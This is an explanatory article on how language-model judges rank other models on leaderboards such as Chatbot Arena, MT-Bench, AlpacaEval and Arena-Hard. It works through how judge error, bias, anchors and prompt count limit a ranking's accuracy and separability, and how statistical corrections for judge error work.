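# AI-judged leaderboards when the ranked models are stronger than the judge

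## How a language model ranks other models, and the ways a ranking can run out of room

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Developers release new models every few weeks, and buyers, researchers and rival developers compare them using leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by the quality of their answers. A short script can mark the answers when a request has one right answer, but most requests have no single right answer. A script can't mark a travel blog post, for example, and having people do it is slow and expensive. Since 2023, many leaderboards have therefore used another language model, which researchers call the judge, to mark the answers.

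Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early systematic test of language models as judges. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judge pairs of answers and compared its verdicts with those of 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. But GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models whose answers it judged, and a judge does not keep that advantage for long. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use the term "evaluation frontier" for the situation in which a judge has to assess a newly released model that may be better than itself. People most want a ranking in this situation because little is known yet about the new model.

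### From prompts to a ranking

Every model under test (a contestant) answers the same fixed set of prompts. The judge then receives each prompt with one or two answers and instructions for assessing them. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that single-answer grading takes less computation but can miss small differences between two particular models, and that marks are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge is changed.

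The verdict in a pairwise comparison can also depend on the order of the answers. When the same researchers showed GPT-4 two similar answers from one model and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. In another 30% of cases, it favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

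The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 judgments. Most leaderboards need fewer because they compare each model only with one fixed model, called the anchor. In the same study, this reduced the number of judgments to 16,500.

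The simplest summary of the verdicts is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the contestant's answer to its opponent's, counting each tie as half a win. A contestant that wins 300 of 500 prompts, ties 40 and loses 160 has a win rate of 64%.

A win rate depends on the opponent, though. The Bradley-Terry model puts contestants that have met different opponents on one scale by giving each a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). That is 50% when the scores are equal, about 57% when A leads by 0.3 and about 91% when A leads by 2.3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on the same kind of curve, but they update after every game, so the order of the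 games affects the result. When each contestant has met only the anchor, the Bradley-Terry fit converts every win rate into a score by the same formula and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The operators use a bootstrap to estimate how much of the result comes from luck in the choice of prompts. They draw 500 prompts at random from their set of 500, allowing repeats, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all, and then recompute every score. They repeat this many times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval. If two models' intervals overlap, the leaderboard does not clearly separate them. The leaderboard's separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap.

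### The human vote and four attempts to predict it

LMSYS, a research organisation, opened the public website Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote. The visitor then chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turns these votes into Bradley-Terry scores. A model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Four AI-judged benchmarks were developed alongside the site as cheaper ways to estimate the same human preferences.

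MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's reply, and a model's final score is the mean over its 160 replies. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, so a better model could score only about one point higher.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, as both judge and anchor. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the contestant's answer is better than the anchor's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the anchor scores 50% against itself by construction. Because the judge favoured long answers, Dubois and colleagues added a regression that estimates what the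 win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

LMSYS released Arena-Hard in April 2024. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) lists robust separation of models as its first aim and agreement with human preference as its second. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 (version 0314) on a five-step scale. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and computes bootstrap confidence intervals.

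*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from real conversations between people and chatbots. It gives the judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. The judge compares each ranked model's answers with those of three anchor models of different strength, instead of one. A ranked model earns 1 point for a much better answer than the anchor's, half a point for a slightly better one and nothing for a tie, and loses the same amounts for worse ones. Its result is the average over all three anchors. For a separate score, the judge rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

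Operators have since replaced some of these judges, but they still check a benchmark in much the same way, by comparing its ranking of the models with the human voters' ranking. A common measure is Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of models that both rankings place in the same order, subtracts the number they place in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Five models make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) corrects for ties by dividing P − Q by √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where P and Q count the agreeing and disagreeing pairs and T and U count the ties in each ranking. Because every pair has the same weight, a benchmark can score well over a wide field of models and still get the order of the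 top few wrong.

### What "stronger than the judge" can mean

Calling a ranked model "stronger than the judge" can mean that it places higher on the leaderboard, that it solves more problems, or that it answered a particular prompt better than the judge would have. A model can be stronger in one of these senses but not another, and the judge evaluates answers one prompt at a time.

A model's place on a leaderboard is based on an average over many prompts. A model that beats the judge's own answers 60% of the time fails to beat them on the other 40% of prompts, and on those the judge is not the weaker model. The place also reflects the judge's biases. Dubois and colleagues entered GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval twice, telling it once to be as concise as possible and once to give as much detail as possible. Before any correction for length, the same model had a win rate of 22.9% with the concise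 answers and 64.3% with the detailed ones.

A model's place on the judge's own leaderboard is also odd evidence against the judge, because the judge's verdicts produced the ranking. In the Arena-Hard results that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* displays, six models rank above a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the judge. OpenAI's o1-mini leads with 0.79, against 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo. Whatever limits the judge had, they did not stop it from rating six models above its close relative, but the scores don't show whether it put those six in the right order.

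A judge's ability to solve problems is a better guide to the quality of its verdicts, but still a rough one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges mark other models' answers more accurately on questions the judges themselves answer correctly. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models which solve more problems judge better on average, and that judging accuracy rose to around 95% when the researchers supplied the correct answer. Yet the same models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve.

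Zheng and colleagues had already observed this in GPT-4. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. At least one of these was an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. The wrong answers it was judging had misled it. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then given it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The contestants, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, were far weaker than GPT-4, so a judge can miss a real difference even when every contestant is weaker than it is.

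A judge can still be useful on prompts that are beyond its ability. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model judged pairs of answers from a smaller one. One answer in each pair drew on a user's feedback and should have been better. The judge picked that answer 87.7% of the time on prompts where it could improve the answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. That is a large drop, but the lower figure is still well above the 50% expected by chance.

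### Four causes of a crowded top

When the ten best models on a leaderboard score within a few points of one another and their intervals overlap, the judge is the obvious explanation. Faults in the prompts or the anchor can produce the same result, and a better judge would not fix them.

The prompts may be too easy. Lin and colleagues cite one from AlpacaEval: "What is the capital of Australia?" Any capable model answers Canberra, so the verdict can depend only on style or chance. Li and colleagues found that easier prompts separate models less well.

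The anchor may be too strong or too weak. Xu and colleagues give a toy example in which the anchor beats two contestants on every prompt, so both have a win rate of 0 although one is better than the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues came close to this when they used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. On about 500 of them, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared.

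A weak anchor also makes contestants hard to tell apart. It creates a score ceiling, where the contestants win almost every comparison regardless of the judge. If two contestants are 0.3 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, their win rates are 50% and 57% against an anchor level with the weaker one, but 91% and 93% against an anchor 2.3 points lower. The Bradley-Terry fit converts that gap of two percentage points back to 0.3, but it also magnifies the sampling error, making each interval nearly twice as wide.

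A benchmark may have too few prompts to separate models of similar quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts are needed to detect a small edge, where one model does better on 55% of the prompts on which the two get different results against the anchor. An 80% chance of detecting that edge at the usual 5% significance level requires 617 such prompts. Prompts on which both models get the same result don't count, and with o3 as the anchor these made up 55% of the total, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts but has only 750. An edge of 70 to 30 would need only 83, so a benchmark of this size can easily separate good models from poor ones and still fail to separate good models from each other.

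The judge may also be unable to tell the models apart, which is the only one of the four causes that is a judge ceiling. ELITR-Bench, a test of questions about meetings, had GPT-4 mark answers from 1 to 10. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), comparison with human marks showed that GPT-4's scores fell into only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10), so the upper half of the scale amounted to a single grade. Adding prompts would not help much, because a judge that cannot detect a difference will only confirm the tie more precisely.

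Crowding on a real leaderboard has a mix of causes, and one may be that the best models are about equally good at the tasks. Researchers therefore have to show how much of the crowding the judge causes, which is harder than showing that crowding exists. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human voters fell from nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models to 70% for the closest. That pattern could come from a judge that had reached its limit, or from answers so similar in quality that two humans would often disagree about them too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can keep the prompts, answers and anchor fixed and change only the judge, or they can give the judge answers of known quality.

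## Theory: what a judge's errors do to a ranking

Two judges with the same error rate can distort a leaderboard in very different ways. Mistakes that are unrelated to which model wrote the answer shrink the gaps between models but leave their order intact, while mistakes that favour some models over others can reverse the order.

### Random error

Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on a share p of the prompts, and the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability e, whichever model deserved to win. A then collects wins in two ways. Either A was better and the judge got it right, which has probability p(1 − e), or B was better and the judge got it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

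observed win rate = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

A judge with error rate e multiplies the gap between model A's true win rate and 50% by 1 − 2e. If A is better on 60% of prompts, a judge that errs 10% of the time gives it a win rate of 58%, and a judge that errs 40% of the time gives it 52%. At e = 0.5, the verdicts are random and every pair of models looks tied. At lower error rates, the better model still comes out ahead on average.

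More prompts can make up for this compression, but the number needed grows as the observed win rate gets closer to 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting A's lead with about 1.55 / (observed win rate − 0.5)² comparisons.

| Judge's error rate | Observed win rate (true rate 60%) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | about 155 |
| 10% | 58% | about 240 |
| 20% | 56% | about 430 |
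| 30% | 54% | about 970 |
| 40% | 52% | about 3,900 |

As the judge's error rate rises, the number of comparisons needed to detect a given lead grows slowly at first and then very fast. Most benchmarks have a fixed number of prompts, so the smallest detectable lead grows instead. With 500 prompts, a test can detect a true win rate of about 56% if the judge is perfect, but the rate would have to be about 78% if the judge errs 40% of the time. Extra comparisons have to come from new prompts, because rerunning the same judge on the same two answers removes only the part of its error that changes from run to run. An error that comes from misinterpreting a tax question, for example, will probably recur every time.

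A judge may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula with two rates. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of truly good answers that the judge accepts, and the specificity q₀ is the share of truly bad answers that it rejects. If a model's true success rate is θ, the judge on average reports a success rate of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). When both rates equal 1 − e, this is the formula above. For a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that succeeds 30% of the time appears to succeed 48% of the time, while models at 85% and 90% appear at 81% and 84%. The judge overrates the weak model, underrates the strong ones and shrinks the gap between the strong ones from five points to three, but the order of the three models stays the same.

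A ranking can survive a judge's errors if the error rate is the same for every model, but unequal error rates can reverse it. Suppose A beats the anchor model on 70% of prompts and B on 65%, and the judge picks the wrong winner in 20% of A's comparisons but only 5% of B's. A's observed win rate is then 62% and B's is 63.5%, so B ranks first. The reversal comes from the judge's lower accuracy on A's comparisons, not from a preference for B. This could easily happen if A's answers more often go beyond the judge's knowledge.

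In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) build compression into the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge a sensitivity γ, which multiplies every difference in score. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and near γ = 0 the verdicts are almost random. A judge with γ = 0.5 turns a gap of 0.3 into 0.15, so the better model wins 54% of the time instead of 57%. They prove that doubling all the gaps between models and halving all the sensitivities leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. One judge's verdicts therefore can't show whether the models are close together or the judge is insensitive. Adding a second judge shows which of the two is more sensitive, but not how far both fall short of a perfect judge.

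### Systematic error

A systematic error pushes verdicts towards some models and away from others. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, work out when this puts a pair in the wrong order. Give each contestant a true quality θ and a measure x of some feature the judge likes regardless of quality, such as elaborate phrasing. If c is the strength of that liking, the judge ranks contestants by θ + cx instead of θ. When i is truly better than j, the judge still places j first if

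θᵢ − θⱼ < c(xⱼ − xᵢ)

In words, the order flips when j's advantage in style is worth more to the judge than i's advantage in quality.

Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so A should win 57% of comparisons, but the judge's preference for B's style adds 0.5 to B's score. B then appears 0.2 ahead, and A wins only 45%. After 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is about 35% to 55%, so the result is inconclusive. After 1,000 it is 42% to 48%, and after 10,000 it is 44% to 46%. More comparisons make the wrong order look certain. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the error, because every resample contains the same bias.

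The condition also explains why a bias can go unnoticed for years and then matter a great deal. A style bonus of 0.5 cannot overturn a quality gap of 2, so the judge correctly ranks models that differ widely in quality and agrees well with human voters. Among the best few models, the quality gaps may be only 0.1 or 0.2, and the same bonus decides the order. The bonus does not affect the order of two models that write in the same style, because both receive it and it cancels.

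Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this on answers of known quality, which they assembled from true and false statements in response to factual questions. They padded some answers with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content, then asked fifteen judges to compare the answers in sets of 30. Exactly five answers in each set were entirely correct. With ordinary win-counting, the top five from the small model Llama-3.1-8B included on average only half of the correct answers, and the top five from GPT-4o-mini included 56%. More comparisons did not help the biased judges. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five every time, although each was tested on only one to three sets. Stronger judges seem much less affected by padding. But the facts were simple, so the experiment doesn't show how the same judges would treat answers better than their own.

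A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge whose verdicts match the truth at a rate r can still move a model's score up or down by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case it moves one model up and another down, so the order is guaranteed only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the figure Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, that gap is 30 percentage points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two percentage points apart, the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time on each of them. Real errors partly cancel, and most judges will do much better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether a particular judge does.

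### The judge as the answer key

A judge may also favour the answers it would have given. Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has made the best-known argument about the consequences.

To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), paid assessors read the documents and mark the relevant ones. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues against using a language model for this. The marks define a perfect score, so no search engine can score higher than a copy of whatever produced them. An engine that finds a relevant document the model overlooked loses points for it. Soboroff concludes that each better new model will score worse than the old one, and that model-made marks can rank only those systems that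 are weaker than the state of the art at the time the marks were made.

Yes-or-no questions make the effect easy to see. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of them and its answers count as the truth. A copy of the judge scores 100%. A flawless system scores 80%, because it disagrees with the judge on every question the judge gets wrong. The scores in between depend on whether the contestants share the judge's mistakes:

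| Contestant's true accuracy | Score if its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's | Score if it is right wherever the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The middle column applies the random-error formula with e = 0.2, so the gaps shrink but the order stays correct. In the right-hand column, the same judge, with the same accuracy, reverses the ranking completely. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-answer questions when every contestant is right wherever the judge is right. They cite earlier research on image and text classifiers, which found that better systems mostly got right whatever worse systems did, and more. Language models may follow this pattern too, though not perfectly. Dorner and colleagues marked the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which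 are 79% accurate. The resulting ranking was badly disturbed but not fully reversed.

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues found a related effect when they marked documents as relevant at random from the pool that competing search engines had returned. The best engines appeared to be among the worst. Two other researchers later explained that the random marks in effect rewarded engines for returning the same documents as everyone else, while the best engines did well by finding documents the others missed. An answer key based on typical results penalises unusual ones, even when they are better.

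*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the "copy of the judge". It uses Umbrela, the language-model judge that scored a 2024 TREC task, to re-sort the search results of the systems submitted to that task. According to human assessors, this improved the results. But Umbrela then gave twelve systems more than 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human marks. Umbrela and the humans disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original submissions.

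Laura Dietz, that paper's lead author, has since described a limit that does not depend on any overlap between judge and contestant. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* calls it the "LLM Knowledge Ceiling". A judge can distinguish systems only by qualities it knows enough to recognise as relevant. Once all the leading systems satisfy everything it would check, it scores them alike even though some are better. The better systems gain no points for being better, rather than losing points as in Soboroff's argument, so scores at the top of a leaderboard would bunch together or tie. Dietz presents this as a testable claim and suggests checking whether a judge can still separate good systems from the best ones after developers have used judges to improve them. The paper reports no such test.

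### When judging is easier than answering

Soboroff's argument assumes that finding relevant documents and judging them are the same problem. He writes that if a model were a good judge of relevance, people would simply use it as the search engine. This is a fair account of marking documents one at a time. It fits a chatbot leaderboard less well, because the judge there compares two answers without first having to produce an answer key, and picking the better answer can be much easier than writing either one.

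Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check by multiplication that 89 × 97 is right and 87 × 99 is wrong. A judge that would have failed to find the factors can still pick the right answer, so in that case its inability to solve the problem doesn't limit its ability to judge the answers. Many practical requests have parts that can be checked this way, such as whether a proposed timetable has a clash or a summary includes the main finding. The user-feedback experiment described earlier also suggests this, since the judge did well above chance even on prompts beyond its own ability.

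Other tasks have no such shortcut. If only a specialist would notice a mistake in a treatment plan, a judge without that knowledge has no simple way to find it. Judging can also be harder than answering, as when GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to mathematics questions after reading them. The first formula depends on the judge's error rate e on the answers it is judging. A judge weaker than the contestant tends to have a higher e, but the increase varies from task to task and is sometimes very small.

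A judge can also have help. Soboroff allows that a model can fairly mark systems that know less than it does, for instance if it has been trained on human judgments for the test queries. School exams work on the same principle, and a candidate can outperform most people because those taking the exam did not write the answer key. When an expert supplies a correct answer or a rubric, the judge needs less knowledge of the subject because it mainly has to recognise whether the contestant's text matches. Several newer benchmarks rely on this approach, which removes much of the dependence on the judge's own ability.

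A reference answer also limits the evaluation to the ability of whoever wrote it. A contestant with a better solution than the expert's can lose marks, for the same reason that a flawless system lost them in the table above. Dietz's conditions for a trustworthy judge include human-written material that a language model could not have guessed. If the model could have produced the reference from the question alone, the evaluation only checks whether two models agree. Dietz concedes that people find such material increasingly difficult to write.

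### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, it seems natural to work backwards from its verdicts to the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on such corrections, sets out the classical method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the two-rate formula for θ:

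estimated true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, an observed 81% becomes (0.81 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 85%. Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ by having people label a sample of the answers and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues applied this correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the labelled pairs set aside for measuring its error rates. It brought the average error in the win rates of six models close to zero. But the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to separate models near the top of a leaderboard, because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies the noise as well as restoring the compressed gaps to their true size. Lee and colleagues also asked whether it would be better to use the human labels to estimate the win rate directly,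 without a judge. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, their formula implies that it must be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on the Arena data was good enough, though stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons.

The method also assumes that error rates measured on one set of answers hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption when comparing AI-written and human reviews of scientific papers. To count how often two reviews raised similar points, it measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs.

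Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them to correct its verdicts on every new model can make comparisons between models less accurate than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test and a larger model, Mistral Large, marked them. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers and clearly better on Qwen's, so one pair of error rates could not fit both. With separate rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points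 behind to 53 ahead. Both models were far from the frontier, so a correction can fail this badly even when the judge is not weaker than the models it ranks.

Fiedler had more success with a method that uses human labels on each model's own answers to estimate how far off the judge's verdicts are for that model. In the biology test it put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, roughly three times the true margin. The method also needs new labels for every new model. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get a more accurate estimate from a small set of labels by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given those labels. In their tests this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. If the true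 error rates lie outside the range, the estimate is biased.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human labeling any unbiased correction of this kind can save. When the judge is no more accurate than the contestant, and judging is about as hard as answering, adding unlimited judge verdicts to a set of human labels improves precision at most as much as doubling the labels. For win rates, the proof applies only if the contestant's win rate is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with people. This is unusual between close rivals, but the savings there are often small too. If a contestant truly wins 60% of comparisons and the judge errs at random on 20%, then by the same mathematics, adding the verdicts is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, this multiplier stayed below two except when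 leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. A judge can therefore make human evaluation of a new frontier model somewhat cheaper, but it can't replace most of the human labels.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's biases from the comparisons alone, without human judgments. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that this fails for the simple style bias described above. The judge's verdicts depend only on θ + cx, so assuming a larger bias and correspondingly lower quality for the stylish contestants predicts exactly the same verdicts. In 48 tests with real judges, the comparisons gave no information about how to separate quality from bias, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The corrected scores that the usual software reports depend on its built-in assumption that quality and style are unrelated. In a collection of human-scored summaries where longer texts were better, the correction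 reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. One remedy is to have the judge compare plain and elaborate versions of the same content. Any preference must then be due to style, so these comparisons can be used to estimate the size of the bias.

With several judges, Xu, Tan and colleagues' model can use each judge's sensitivity to give the more discerning ones more weight. In simulations with judges of unequal sensitivity, treating them all alike produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores increasingly often as comparisons accumulated. On early Chatbot Arena data, the weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. But the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and it measures each judge's sensitivity against the ranking that the judges jointly produce. If most of them share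 a bias, the biased judges will look reliable, and the only judge that recognises the best model may get the least weight.

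## Measuring resolution: separability, overlapping intervals and ties

Correlation with the human ranking doesn't account for how uncertain each model's score is, so it doesn't show which models can be reliably told apart on a benchmark. When LMSYS released Arena-Hard in April 2024, it therefore also reported separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

### Counting the separated pairs

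Three models from the first Arena-Hard leaderboard show how the count works:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 44.7 to 49.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 38.7 to 44.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.1 | 38.6 to 43.5 |

Sonnet's interval lies above Haiku's and Llama's, which overlap almost completely. The benchmark separates two of the three pairs, so its separability for this set is 67%.

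Sonnet's interval starts only 0.7 points above the top of Haiku's, and the ends of the intervals are uncertain because LMSYS drew only 100 resamples. Claude 3 Opus scores 60.4 in both the announcement and the later paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, but its interval starts at 57.1 in the announcement and 57.9 in the paper. A shift of that size could make two narrowly separated intervals overlap.

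LMSYS compared four benchmarks on the same 20 models, which make 190 pairs:

| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated | Agreement with human ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 | 26.1% | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 83.2% | 158 | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 166 | 89.1% | 0.07 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 85.8% | 163 | – | – |

Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs with 1,000 verdicts per model than Chatbot Arena did with over 10,000 votes per model. But the models compared were those of early 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B, so most were clearly weaker than the judge.

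MT-Bench now has less room to separate models than it once did. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers of ten newer models an average mark of 9.58 out of 10. This ceiling depends partly on the judge, since average marks differed by about two points from one judge to another.

### Penalising false confidence

A benchmark that separates many pairs of models is misleading if it puts them in the wrong order, so LMSYS added two measures that use the human ranking as the reference.

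Agreement with confidence is an average score over every pair of models that the human votes separate. A benchmark scores 1 for a pair if it separates the two models in the same order as the votes, -1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if its intervals overlap. The later paper describes an average over all pairs, but its figure of 90.9% for Arena-Hard would then be impossible, because the human votes separate only 85.8% of them. MT-Bench scored only 26.1% because it left most pairs undecided. The 43 pairs it separated are about 26% of the 163 that the human votes separated, so nearly all of its confident orderings must have matched the human ones.

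The pair-rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. For each pair, the bootstrapped scores give a probability P that the first model is worse than the second. The outcome O is 1 if the human ranking puts it lower and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average over all pairs of

(P − O)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gave 50% would score 0.25. In the example above, Haiku's lead of 0.4 points over Llama amounts to a forecast that Haiku has about a 59% chance of being better. That forecast scores 0.17 if right and 0.35 if wrong. Sonnet's lead over Haiku amounts to a forecast above 99%, which scores almost 0 if right and nearly 1 if wrong. MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval on this measure, even though AlpacaEval separated more than three times as many pairs.

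The same check exposes judges that are confident but wrong. Li and colleagues had several models judge the same Arena-Hard answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro separated 82.1% of pairs and Llama 3 70B separated 81.6%, so by separability alone they were about equally good judges. But Gemini's agreement with the human ranking was 84.8% and Llama's was 65.6%, with Brier scores of 0.064 and 0.196. Llama's figures imply that it confidently reversed at least ten of the pairs that the human votes separate, and the bootstrap did not detect these errors.

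### What an overlap means

Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two models each have an interval of ±2.5 points, their scores must differ by 5 points before the intervals stop overlapping. A significance test at the 5% level, treating the two scores as independent, would need a difference of only about 3.5. In practice the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Comparing them prompt by prompt usually removes some of the chance variation they share and makes smaller differences detectable.

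Ayyagari uses a paired test of this kind. It resamples the prompts for two neighbouring models together and counts how often the higher-ranked one stays ahead. If that happens in fewer than 95% of 20,000 resamples, the pair counts as unresolved. Ayyagari applied the test to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, depending on the benchmark. Across four judges, two to seven pairs were unresolved.

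The main cause of the uncertainty was the limited number of prompts. Gemini changed its verdict between identical runs in only about 5% of cases on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and most of the uncertainty would have remained even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Switching to a different judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs, although a length limit cut off some of the answers and may have contributed. A confidence interval computed from one judge's verdicts doesn't account for this disagreement.

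### Judge, test and participants

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Model Council* that separability depends on how well the judge discriminates, how well the test discriminates, and how much the participants differ in ability. Any one of these factors can reduce separability to zero.

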